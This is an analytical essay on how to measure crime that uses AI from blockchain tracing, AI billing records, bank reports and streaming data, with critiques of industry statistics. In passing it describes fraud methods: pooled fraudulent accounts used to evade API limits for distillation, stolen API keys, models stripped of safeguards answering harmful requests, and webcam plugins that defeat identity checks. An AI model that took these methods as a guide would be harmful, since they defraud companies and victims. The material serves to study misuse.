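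For years, no one outside the industry could say how often the labels were wrong. In 2023, during a court case, Chainalysis confirmed that it had not recorded false positive or false negative rates for its software, according to CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023). *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the company's labels with the true address lists of three criminal services that police had seized. False positives were below 0.5%. Chainalysis had found 25% of the addresses belonging to BestMixer, which scrambled customers' coins to hide their origin, and 79% and 95% of those belonging to the drug markets Hansa and Wall Street Market, according to rounded figures in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026). The Chainalysis product page advertises "95% illicit address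 coverage", which matches the highest of the three results.

MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026), an article by critics of tracing software, objects that the industry already knew these three services well, so the software may do worse on unfamiliar ones. That objection is fair, but the article's own test is less convincing because it used transactions from Tornado Cash, a mixing service on Ethereum, rewritten in Bitcoin's format. The article admits that the co-spend heuristic's assumptions don't hold for Tornado Cash at all, which weakens its finding of false positive rates of at least 7%. The Delft study is the better guide, and it suggests that the labels are mostly right but many are missing. However, none of its three services was a scam, and no one appears to have published a similar test for AI vendors on Tron.

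### The comparison in the Senate testimony

Jacqueline Burns Koven, the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, presented the AI comparison to the US Senate's Committee on Aging. The vendors in question are Chinese, often operate on Telegram, and sell face-swap software, deepfake tools and language models. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, gives these figures:

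| Measure | Scams with a visible payment to an AI vendor | Scams without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

She adds that 76% of the linked scams fall in the "high-value/high-volume quadrant" of a chart that plots daily revenue against the rate of incoming transfers. This share is less striking than it sounds. If the chart is divided at the medians, that quadrant would hold a quarter of all scams even if the two measures were unrelated, and half if they rose and fell together. Scams that receive more transfers surely tend to receive more money, so the right benchmark for the 76% is probably closer to half than to a quarter.

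Burns Koven interprets the extra transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers "reach and manage more victims simultaneously", and the extra revenue as a sign that it makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures give little support to the claim about persuasion. Daily revenue divided by daily transfers is $138 for the linked scams and $133 for the others, so almost all of the difference in daily revenue comes from the number of transfers. This calculation is crude because it divides a median by a mean. Asia Times, which republished the company's report, gives an average scam payment of $2,764 for 2025, about twenty times as much. AI could also persuade a larger share of targets to pay without raising the amount each one pays, which would increase the number of transfers just as contacting more people would.

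Neither the testimony nor the republished report states how many operations are in each group, so a few very large ones could account for much of the $3.2 million average. The report also doesn't say whether Chainalysis compared scams of the same type. Vendors of live face swaps presumably sell to many pig-butchering gangs, while the comparison group may include many small blackmail schemes that have no use for a face swap. If so, some of the gap reflects the type of scam.

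### AI users in the comparison group

Burns Koven says many scammers buy AI tools through traditional payment channels. Their scams are in the $719,000 group, as are any that use free chatbots or self-hosted open-source software. There are probably many such scams. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from a rival tracing firm, describes scammers using AI in nearly every part of their operations, from listing targets to conversing with them.

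Press coverage mostly omitted this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Report estimates USD17 billion worth of Bitcoin was stolen in 2025 alone* contrasts "AI-powered scams" with "conventional social engineering tactics", which implies that nobody in the comparison group used AI. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the gap as "the same operation reaching more people", although the two groups consist of different operations. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) describes scammers' use of AI as "leading to" $14 billion in losses, but that figure is the company's total for every crypto scam it had found that year, with or without AI. The summary is part of an incident monitor entry, which carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

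Hidden AI users would make the tools look less effective than they are. Suppose AI doubles a scam's revenue from $500,000 to $1 million, and 60% of the scams with no visible purchase use it anyway. The comparison group then averages $800,000:

0.4 × $500,000 + 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $800,000

The linked scams average $1 million, so a true doubling shows up as a difference of only 25%. If this were the only flaw, AI's real effect would be larger than 4.5 times.

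### How a fivefold gap can arise without any effect

Selection by size pushes in the opposite direction, and the testimony contains good evidence of it. Burns Koven reports that scams using phishing kits, ready-made packages of fake websites and message templates, are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams. For scams that buy social media accounts in bulk, the figure is 238. She doesn't define "effective", but the numbers are far too large to be the effect of the purchase. Some of these kits probably cost less than $500, according to Asia Times. If a kit really multiplied revenue by 688, a gang making $10,000 could spend $500 on a kit and make $6.9 million.

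The average payment is only four times as large for scams with phishing kits, and twice as large for those with bulk accounts. The rest of the difference must come from the number of payments, which is about 172 times as high for scams with kits and 119 times as high for those with bulk accounts. A more natural explanation is that only big operations need supplies in bulk, so almost any visible purchase is a sign of a big operation. Payments to an AI vendor would be such a sign too.

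A hypothetical market shows how large this effect could be. It has 1,000 scams, of which 900 earn $0.3 million each and 100 earn $5 million each. AI does not change any scam's revenue. Large scams buy more and use more wallets, so analysts can trace an AI purchase to 30% of them but to only 2% of the small ones.

| | Purchase visible | No purchase visible |
|---|---|---|
| Small scams ($0.3 million each) | 18 | 882 |
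| Large scams ($5 million each) | 30 | 70 |
| Total revenue | $155.4 million | $614.6 million |
| Average per scam | $3.24 million | $0.65 million |

In this invented market, the linked scams earn five times as much as the rest on average, slightly more than the gap Chainalysis found, although the tools did nothing. Almost two thirds of the linked scams are large, against 7% of the rest, and comparing scams within each size group makes the difference in earnings disappear. Because the market was invented to fit the published averages, it doesn't prove that AI has no effect on real scams. But those averages could result from either a powerful tool or a useless one that large operations happen to buy.

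Incomplete address lists could make scams linked to AI vendors appear to earn more than other scams, even if all of them earned the same amount. Suppose every scam earns $4 million, spread evenly over its addresses, and pays for one AI tool from one of those addresses at random. Analysts have found 80% of the addresses for half the scams and 20% for the other half, roughly the range in the Delft study. A scam in the first group appears to earn $3.2 million and has an 80% chance of being linked to its purchase. A scam in the second appears to earn $0.8 million and has a 20% chance. On average, the linked scams would appear to earn $2.72 million and the others $1.28 million, although they all earned the same amount and bought the same tool.

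### Following the same scams over time

A fairer comparison would match each buyer with scams that looked similar before the purchase. For each scam that paid an AI vendor in June, for example, the analyst would find others of the same type and age, with similar revenue from March to May and a similar number of known addresses, then compare how they all did afterwards. The matching should use revenue from before the purchase because, if a tool turned a small scam into a large one, comparing that scam with other large ones would hide the improvement.

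Comparing each scam's revenue before and after the purchase would then control for whatever stays constant about it, such as a skilled manager or a good list of targets. Suppose buyers took in $100,000 a month before the purchase and $130,000 after it, while matched scams went from $100,000 to $120,000 over the same months. Subtracting the matched scams' $20,000 growth from the buyers' $30,000 growth gives an estimate of $10,000 a month added by AI. The company could run this analysis on data it already holds, since every transfer has a date.

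A gang's revenue might rise after it buys face-swap software only because it moved into a bigger building and hired fifty people the same week. One check is to see whether buyers were already growing faster than their matches before they paid. Another is to repeat the analysis with purchases unrelated to AI, such as the tasers and electrified shackles that some marketplaces sell for controlling trafficked workers, according to the guest commentary for RUSI. If revenue rises as much after gangs buy these as after they buy face-swap software, expansion is the likelier cause. A gang might also have been paying for a chatbot by card for a year before its first visible purchase of AI, which would make the measured effect too small.

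The closest existing analysis is Chainalysis's comparison of receipts at AI vendors on Huione Guarantee with receipts at five large pig-butchering scams. When the vendors' receipts rose, the scams' receipts rose 2 to 11 days later, and the vendors' receipts rose again 20 to 27 days after that. Chainalysis concludes that scammers were probably reinvesting their proceeds in AI. If so, high revenue leads to AI purchases, and a scam that is doing well for any reason will end up among the scams linked to AI vendors by payments.

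The earlier half of the cycle is weaker evidence for an effect of AI than it looks. New victims of pig butchering rarely pay within 11 days, although a face swap on a video call might convince someone who was already hesitating. Holidays may also make the two series move together. Burns Koven shows that receipts from pig butchering drop during the week of Chinese New Year. If vendors take the same days off, their sales would fall and recover along with the scams' receipts even if the AI tools had no effect.

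### Totals that grow after publication

Tracing firms can count only the scam addresses they have found, and they keep finding more for years after the money moved. Their estimates of the total taken by crypto scams are therefore minimums, which they usually revise upwards in later editions.

In February 2025 Chainalysis estimated 2024 scam revenue at $9.9 billion or more. By January 2026 it had raised that estimate to $12 billion, close to the $12.4 billion it had projected, as Asia Times reports. By then it had found $14 billion for 2025, and it projected that this would pass $17 billion because its annual estimates had grown by an average of 24% between editions. A heading in Burns Koven reads "$17B stolen in 2025", with no indication that about $3 billion of that was a forecast.

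The figures behind the average vary widely by year. The company first estimated $4.6 billion for 2023, according to Trend Micro, but Burns Koven puts each of the past five years above $12 billion. The company's total for all criminal activity in 2023 nearly doubled within a year. The original total for 2024 was $40.9 billion, and Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* gives the revised total as $57.2 billion.

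| Estimate by Chainalysis | First published | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, 2023 | $4.6 billion | over $12 billion | at least 160% |
| Scams, 2024 | $9.9 billion | $12 billion | 21% |
| Scams, 2025 | $14 billion | $17 billion (projected) | 21% |
| All crime, 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | 90% |
| All crime, 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion | 40% |

Some of the increase comes from a change of method. In 2024 the company began to include addresses that its Signals system flagged as suspicious. Previously it had required documents tying an address to a criminal. The acquisition of Alterya, a fraud-detection firm, was due to raise the figure further.

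Scam revenue figures are always least complete for the most recent year, so they tend to show a decline. In early 2024 Chainalysis reported that scam revenue had dropped 29.2% in 2023 and seemed to be trending down worldwide, even though the FBI's complaint data had been rising through 2022. A year later, the first estimate for 2024 also showed a decline, but this time Chainalysis warned that revisions would probably make 2024 a record year. Anyone who treated the 29.2% drop as final could have concluded that scams were declining just as generative AI became widely available.

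Growth from 2024 to 2025 depends on which editions one compares. It is 17% from the revised 2024 figure to the first 2025 figure, 41% from the first 2024 figure to the first 2025 figure, and 42% from the revised 2024 figure to the 2025 projection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* (2026) gives the 2024 total as $13 billion, which conflicts with the company's own number and would reduce the 17% to 8%.

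Comparing first figures is the most sensible choice, because both had about the same time to mature. It still assumes that the firm was equally good at finding addresses in both years. If M is the measured total, T the true total and c the share that the firm has found, then M = c × T, and

T₂₀₂₅ / T₂₀₂₄ = (M₂₀₂₅ / M₂₀₂₄) ÷ (c₂₀₂₅ / c₂₀₂₄)

Suppose the firm had found 60% of scam revenue when it first reported on 2024, and 70% when it first reported on 2025. Measured growth of 41% would then mean true growth of 21%. No one knows the real shares, but new detection tools probably raised them. Some of the 1,400% growth in impersonation scams that accompanied the AI comparison may also be due to analysts getting better at recognising these scams.

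Trends in the AI vendors' own sales are even less reliable. Chainalysis reports that revenue of AI vendors on Huione Guarantee grew by 1,900% "based on a compound annual growth rate" between 2021 and 2024. That is a twentyfold rise if 1,900% is the total growth, but an 8,000-fold rise over three years if it is literally an annual rate. The marketplace's recorded business also starts in 2021, so the baseline was probably tiny. The dollar amounts are more informative than the growth rate. All of Huione's vendors of scam technology, including sellers of data, hosting and social media services, received at least $375.9 million in 2024. That is about 3% of the $12 billion that scams took, and AI tools accounted for only part of it.

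Estimates of the scam total differ widely between firms. TRM Labs identified $35 billion in scams for 2025, two and a half times the $14 billion that Chainalysis had found and twice what Chainalysis projected. Both firms work from public ledgers, so most of the difference presumably comes from which addresses each has found and what each counts as a scam.

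## Reading subscription and API billing records

Many scammers buy AI by card from mainstream companies, and those payments never appear on a blockchain. The companies bill customers in two main ways. Subscribers pay a fixed price for a chatbot, often around $20 a month. Developers connect software to a model through an API, a channel for automated requests, and pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English.

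A subscription record typically holds the payer's name and email address, part of a card number, the plan and the payment dates. An API record adds the model, the time and the number of tokens. AI companies usually charge different rates for the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes, so someone reading the bill can roughly distinguish a customer who sends long documents and gets short answers from one who asks for long texts.

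Neither record gives the purpose, the person at the keyboard or the outcome. Three thousand tokens of output could be a wedding speech or a batch of phishing emails. An analyst who wants to count offenders from bills has to fill in several unknowns:

offenders = B × (u / a) × m

The number of people who misuse a tool is B × u / a × m, where B is the number of paying accounts, u is the average number of people behind each account, a is the average number of accounts each person uses, and m is the share of those people who misuse the tool. With 100,000 accounts, three people per account, 1.2 accounts per person and a misuse rate of 0.1%, there are 250,000 users, of whom 250 misuse the tool. Billing records supply only the number of accounts. The formula also assumes that the payer agreed to pay and that everyone who uses the tool appears on a bill, which are not always true.

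### Bills that name the victim

An API key is a code that identifies a paying account, so when a thief uses one, the owner gets the bill. One small software business normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models until someone ran up $82,314 in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. An analyst who looked for suspicious customers by the size of their bills would have flagged the victim's account.

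Even very detailed logs may not identify who misused an API key. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a member of a Brazilian family that runs a tire shop reports that a monthly bill of about $44 jumped to $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending. The writer traced 593,546 of roughly 594,000 requests to a single key, but that did not identify the strangers who had used it or show what they had made.

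The offender paid Google nothing, although these charges look like spending on a tool. If the owner has to pay, the $82,314 is a harm-side payment, and the bill is one of the few AI billing records that directly measure a victim's loss. If Google waives the charge, Google bears the loss, which is probably less than $82,314 because the list price includes a profit margin.

The offender may still have paid someone else. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that collected customers' exposed credentials and resold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* (2025) reports that the users made thousands of images that broke the rules. Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys and notified the customers. That figure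 counts stolen credentials, and the number of offenders could be much larger. An unverified tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned one proxy server with more than 3,500 users. Those users' payments went to the resellers and would not appear in Microsoft's accounts.

When an attacker uses a stolen key, billing records can also lead investigators from one victim to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an attacker who stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anyone who traced the bill would have reached the company whose key was stolen.

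Stolen cards cause a slightly different error. The account is in a false name, and the payment may be reversed when the cardholder disputes it, so revenue after refunds leaves out some of the spending most likely to involve crime. Analysts with access to the full records should keep disputed charges in a separate category, along with sudden jumps from a customer's usual spending, such as the software business's jump from about $6 a day to more than $41,000.

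### One payer, many users

Many apps run on another company's model and pay its developer, while the app's users pay the app or pay nothing. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examines traffic through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Chub AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, used 17.4 billion tokens through OpenRouter in one week of April 2025. The developers of those models couldn't tell from a bill how many people accounted for that use.

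If an app has 50,000 users and 500 of them write scam messages with it, the API billing records show one customer, the app's developer. A count of abusive customers will therefore be either one or zero.

Some of these apps are built for crime. TechAfrica News (2026), citing research by Google, reports that Xanthorox, a service advertised on underground markets, claimed to have its own AI but relied on commercial models. Part of what its customers paid may therefore have gone to an ordinary AI company. Adding Xanthorox's revenue to an estimate of that company's revenue from misuse would count that part twice.

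Resellers' billing records are even harder to interpret because the invoices may be false. A receipt for GPT-5 may not correspond to any use of GPT-5. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access to leading models in places where the developers don't offer it. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. The researchers tested 24 model connections at three of the services by comparing the answers with those of known models, and 11 failed to match the model advertised. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% on a set of medical questions through Google and about 37% through all three resellers.

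Using a shadow API is weak evidence of misuse. Zhang and colleagues found these services through code published with research papers, and 187 papers had used them. Many customers were academics who wanted a model that was expensive or unavailable where they worked.

Customers may not know which company's model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. The requests went through fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If one of those customers was a scammer, Moonshot's billing records would list them as a Kimi user, and Anthropic's would list the holder of the fraudulent account instead.

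### Many accounts, one operator

The opposite error is to count one offender hundreds of times. The best-documented examples come from distillation, the standard technique of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic forbids competitors to use Claude for this without permission and doesn't sell access in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Counting accounts rather than companies would give about 24,000 offenders instead of three.

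Payment data helps link such accounts. In the case of DeepSeek, one of the three companies, Anthropic saw shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. This is similar to how Bitcoin addresses are grouped. If one card pays for accounts A and B, and B and C send similar requests in alternating bursts, the same operator probably controls all three.

This evidence can show only that accounts are under common control. The operator is often a proxy service that sells access to many customers. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Anthropic found that Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts paid for with virtual cards, which can have a different number for each account. After a ban, Alibaba moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who attributed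 all of that pool's requests to Alibaba would have combined the activity of at least three companies. Ordinary businesses also share cards across accounts, for instance when one department pays for forty employees.

Anthropic used other evidence to name the companies behind the February campaigns. This included IP addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is much stronger evidence than a shared payment card, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with these companies and argues that the cases support export controls it already favoured.

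The September report gives enough figures to work out how busy the accounts were:

| Company | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | peak day | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

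The averages assume that each company spread its requests evenly and that the accounts made no other requests. If so, a daily limit of 100 requests per account would have caught Alibaba and Zhipu but missed Xiaomi and Moonshot, whose accounts were no busier than an ordinary person's.

Account pools also distort estimates of prevalence. If 1,000 honest customers have one account each and one offender has 250, the offender holds 20% of the accounts but makes up 0.1% of the customers. Both figures are correct, but it would be wrong to report that a fifth of users are offenders.

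None of these numbers measures harm. The use of stolen cards and keys has identifiable victims, but the 151 million exchanges between May and July that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba have no obvious dollar loss.

### Free accounts

People who use a free tier or free trial may leave no payment record. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, has seen state-backed and criminal groups pool accounts and start one free trial after another to get large amounts of access cheaply.

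Stripe, which processes payments for many AI companies, has published the most widely quoted figures on abusive sign-ups. *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc* (Roberts, 2026) reports his statement that token thieves account for one in six new customer sign-ups. In an interview with Every, a technology newsletter, the company also said that people who open multiple accounts make up about 7% of sign-ups at AI companies. The two figures are compatible because the larger one counts attempted sign-ups by any bad actor, while the 7% covers a single type of abuse, according to Subscription Insider's *Stripe's AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout*.

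Neither figure is a share of people. One in six of 1,000 attempted sign-ups is about 167. If each bad actor tried 20 times (an invented number) and everyone else tried once, only about eight people made those 167 attempts, or 1% of everyone who tried to sign up.

The share also differs widely between companies. Roberts mentions a Stripe client whose conversion rate rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 after it blocked fraudulent accounts. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, 22 of every 25 earlier sign-ups, or 88%, had been fraudulent.

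Stripe's growth figures are hard to reconcile. *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (Lin and Wang, 2026) reports that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. In May, Stripe's head of data, Emily Sands, said such abuse had more than doubled over six months. The first figure counts detections, which would rise if the detector improved or more companies started using it. Stripe also benefits from concern about trial abuse because it sells the detector.

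The main victim in these figures is the AI company that gives away computing power. Sands describes thieves who resell the tokens or use them for something unrelated to the product. Some of that use may be fraud against the public, but the "one in six" figure doesn't measure how much.

### A scam costs less than a month of coding

Even an analyst with a perfect list of payers could not use their spending to rank them by harm. Mid-2026 prices from Anthropic put Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, at $1 per million tokens sent and $5 per million written. A scam script that takes 500 tokens to request and 1,500 to write costs:

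500 × $1/1,000,000 + 1,500 × $5/1,000,000 = $0.008

For comparison, a programmer might make 200 requests a day for 20 working days. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that coding requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens and the average answer to requests of all kinds is about 400 tokens.

| Work | Tokens sent | Tokens written | Cost |
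|---|---|---|---|
| One scam script | 500 | 1,500 | $0.008 |
| Conversations with 2,000 targets, 50 replies each | 100 million | 10 million | $150 |
| One month of coding | 80 million | 1.6 million | $88 |

The conversation costs are based on 1,000 tokens sent and 100 written per reply. Suppose the scam does $200,000 of harm, the same as each operation in the earlier hypothetical market for face-swap tools. A gang that lets the model hold every conversation pays $150, which is less than two ordinary programmers would spend. A gang that asks for one script and has its workers type the messages could cause the same losses for less than a cent.

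Real operations can be cheap too. Anthropic's September report describes a network of fake dating apps that generated 2.36 million messages in two weeks, which would cost about $3,500 at these rates and message lengths. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has recently stored, which might cut the programmer's bill by around 70%, but the bill would still be thousands of times the price of the script.

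Misuse is a smaller share of revenue than of users if offenders mostly use the model to write short texts, but it can be a larger share if they run automated attacks or distillation campaigns. Applying the percentage of users who are offenders to a company's revenue assumes that offenders spend as much as everyone else, and there is no reason to expect that.

### Models on the user's own computer

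Anyone with a suitable computer can download a model and run it without an account. They pay for the hardware and electricity, but no AI company bills them. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so these models' share of OpenRouter's traffic could fall while their total use grows.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to measure the supply of models without effective safeguards. They searched Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, using records of the models and datasets each model was built from. Starting with 1,218 known examples, their software identified 11,598 "uncensored" models. They checked a random 84 and confirmed that all were uncensored. Twenty-five models had more than a million downloads each.

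The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular account for almost half of these. Mistral-7B-v0.1 leads with nearly 20 million. It counts as uncensored because it has no built-in moderation, but it is a general-purpose model that researchers and companies use as a starting point for ordinary products. The list also includes GPT-Neo 125M, an old model so small that it would struggle to write a convincing scam message.

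The number of models is also inflated, since about three quarters of them are compressed copies of others. In tests, a sample of the models answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. This measures how the models respond when asked, but the study had no record of what most users asked.

Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. An automated system may download the same model each time it starts, while a person may download it once, use it for two years and pass copies to friends. Nor do the data show what share of downloads lead to misuse. If one in 1,000 did, there would be 179,000 cases, and if one in 100,000 did, there would be about 1,800.

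Payments reappear when someone builds a paid service on one of these models. Lin and colleagues found 52 such web apps. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If all of them had paid, the app would have taken in about $280,000 a month. Most of the 52 apps offered erotic role-play, which the researchers class as malicious. Some role-play involves children or real people, but an adult's conversation with an invented adult character has no victim, so these apps' revenue doesn't measure spending on misuse.

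### Card panels and token counts

Researchers without access to a company's accounts sometimes use card panels, which are collections of anonymised transactions from thousands of consumers. A panel can show how many cardholders pay an AI company and how long they keep paying, but a $20 charge for a general chatbot doesn't show how it was used. A panel can also show whether the same people pay a known nudify site, provided the site's name appears on the statement. Purchases through an app store usually appear as payments to Apple or Google, and panels of ordinary consumers miss most business accounts and cryptocurrency payments.

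OpenRouter's data is more detailed. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic using the time, model and token count of each request, without seeing any text. They took each user's region from the billing address, so they would count a scam compound in Cambodia as American if it paid with a card registered to a US address.

The study identified the subject of requests from labels that a Google classifier gave to about 0.25% of prompts, based on no more than the first 1,000 characters. None of the categories is fraud or abuse, so a romance scam would probably count as role-play or writing. The study included only customers who had agreed to the analysis in return for a discount, and offenders seem less likely than others to agree.

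Token shares also overstate how common long tasks are. Programming made up more than half of all tokens by late 2025, but programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so half the tokens would come from only about 22% of requests. Scams are hard to detect in totals this large. The 2,000-target operation above would use 110 million tokens, or 0.04% of one day's traffic when OpenRouter was handling 250 billion tokens a day.

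### The school-holiday dip

The best-known attempt to infer misuse from this data is a Futurism article about cheating on homework. Use of OpenAI models on OpenRouter peaked at 97.4 billion tokens on 27 May 2025 and fell steeply in early June, which Futurism took as a sign of how heavily students rely on ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to Sherwood News (2025), usage averaged 36.7 billion tokens a day in June, less than half the May average, and began to recover as the new school year approached.

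OpenRouter is a poor source of data on student use, although the timing fits. Its customers are mostly developers and users of specialised apps, while a student who wants an essay can use ChatGPT directly. A few large customers can also change the total. When usage rebounded in September, GPT-4.1 Mini alone produced 26.9 billion tokens in one day, TechRadar reports. One app switching to another model in June could have caused a visible drop.

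The subject labels are also evidence against homework. Aubakirova and colleagues found that science made up more than half of OpenAI's tokens on the platform earlier in 2025, though the labels go back only to May. Across all models, 80% of science traffic was about machine learning and AI. That looks more like technical work, perhaps by a small number of heavy users, than school biology.

A summer dip in usage may have causes other than students being on break. The AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that people use work apps less in summer too. An analyst could distinguish a student effect from a general summer slowdown by comparing regions whose schools close on different dates. If usage falls in each region when its own schools close, students are the likelier cause.

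Even then, the summer dip in use would measure all schoolwork, including requests to explain photosynthesis, not just cheating. Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025) reports a study by the economist David Deming that found people mostly don't hand whole assignments to ChatGPT. Huntington-Klein makes better use of the seasonal pattern in *Little Impact Of ChatGPT Availability On High School Student Test Score Performance*. He used the summer drops of 2023 and 2024 to find areas where students used ChatGPT heavily, and found no meaningful effect on high school test scores in either direction. Cheating could still be common in those areas if its effect on scores is small or if students who use ChatGPT to learn offset it.

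## Using the records of banks and platforms where the money is lost

A scam script costs less than a cent whether the gang that ordered it takes nothing or $200,000, but the victims' banks have records of how much was taken. If a woman sends £8,000 to a fake investment site, her bank has the amount, the date and the receiving account. Her loss is £8,000 minus anything she recovers, so nobody has to guess a conversion rate or a ratio of harm to spending. If her bank refunds her, the bank bears the loss instead, and the total loss stays the same.

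A bank usually has no record of the conversation that led to a payment. After the deepfake video call at the multinational company in Hong Kong, a real employee ordered the transfers. The bank's ledger would show the same transfers if a forged email had fooled that employee. Records of victims' payments are therefore good evidence of how much they lose but poor evidence of whether AI was involved, unless the record keeper also sees the fake content.

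### Suspicious activity reports

American banks sometimes record a suspicion that AI was involved. A bank that suspects fraud or money laundering must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The report lists the people, accounts and amounts, and staff add a narrative of what happened and why it looked suspicious. Individual reports are confidential, so outside researchers depend on FinCEN's published totals. Seven groups of businesses filed more than 4.1 million reports in 2025, 8% more than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.2 million of these.

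In November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert on deepfake fraud (FinCEN, 2024). It asked institutions to write the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in a note field and in the narrative of any report connected with the alert, so that FinCEN can search for the term and find every report that contains it. The bureau maintains a long list of such terms, including one added in July 2026 for fraud against student aid (FinCEN, 2026).

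Most of the alert concerns fake identity documents. Criminals generate or alter a picture of a driving licence, open an account in a false name, and use it to receive and launder money from other frauds. Banks often discover the fake when they recheck the documents a customer supplied to open the account. An image search may match the customer's photo to an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Another warning sign is a customer who uses a webcam plugin during a live identity check, since some plugins can show a prepared video instead of the camera's picture.

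This evidence concerns the account that receives the money, and the victim may have been deceived in some other way. For example, a scammer might use stolen photographs, and no AI, to persuade a man to send $20,000 to an account opened with an AI-generated licence. The receiving bank could file a tagged report for $20,000. A live face swap might persuade a second man to send $20,000 to an account that its real owner has lent to a gang. Neither the sending nor the receiving bank would have much reason to use the tag. The dollar total of tagged reports would include the first loss but miss the second. It would also count a transfer twice if both banks reported it.

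FinCEN does not appear to have published a count of tagged reports. The alert mentions an increase in reports of suspected deepfakes in 2023 and 2024 but gives no number. FinCEN uses the reports to analyze topics such as fentanyl and the financial exploitation of elderly people in its *Financial Trend Analyses*, so it could do the same for deepfakes.

Such a count would be hard to interpret. Thomson Reuters points out that a few large institutions file most of the reports, so trends reflect their practices. If one of them bought deepfake-detection software and rechecked five years of old accounts, the national count could jump without any new fraud. Official counts also leave out continuing and amended reports, which would add about 20%.

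The number of reports is an even worse guide to the amount of money. In an analysis of suspected human smuggling, FinCEN found that banks and similar institutions filed about 3% of the reports, but those reports accounted for 61% of the dollar total. Their average report involved about 50 times as much money as the average report from other filers.

### Fake plays on Deezer

A music streaming service has the song, the plays and the royalty payment in its own systems, so it can connect the use of AI with the money involved. In a typical streaming fraud, someone uploads tracks, has bots play them, and collects the royalties. The royalties usually come from a shared pool, so every fake play takes a little money from musicians with real listeners. With AI, a fraudster can generate as many songs as they want, and a million fake plays are less conspicuous when spread over ten thousand songs than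 when concentrated on one. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that a North Carolina man pleaded guilty to AI-aided streaming fraud in 2026.

The French streaming service Deezer publishes unusually detailed figures on AI-generated music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

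The number of uploads is a poor measure of harm because a song that nobody plays earns no royalties. Uploads have grown ninefold since January 2025, but Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that most of the AI tracks delivered each day are never streamed.

The 85% is a monthly peak, not the average for the year. Deezer (2026) said in a January announcement that the share was up to 85% "depending on the month". The April release's summary gives 85% without that qualification, and its notes also contain the figure "up to 70%", which may be left over from an earlier release.

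The January announcement also reveals that 8% of all streams on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. This makes it possible to work out how much of the detected fraud involved AI-generated music:

3% × 85% = 2.55% of all streams

2.55% ÷ 8% = 32% of fraudulent streams

Most of the fraud Deezer detected therefore used music it had not identified as AI-generated. Tracks it had identified as AI-generated received at most about a third of the fake plays it caught, and about a tenth if they had only 1% of all streams.

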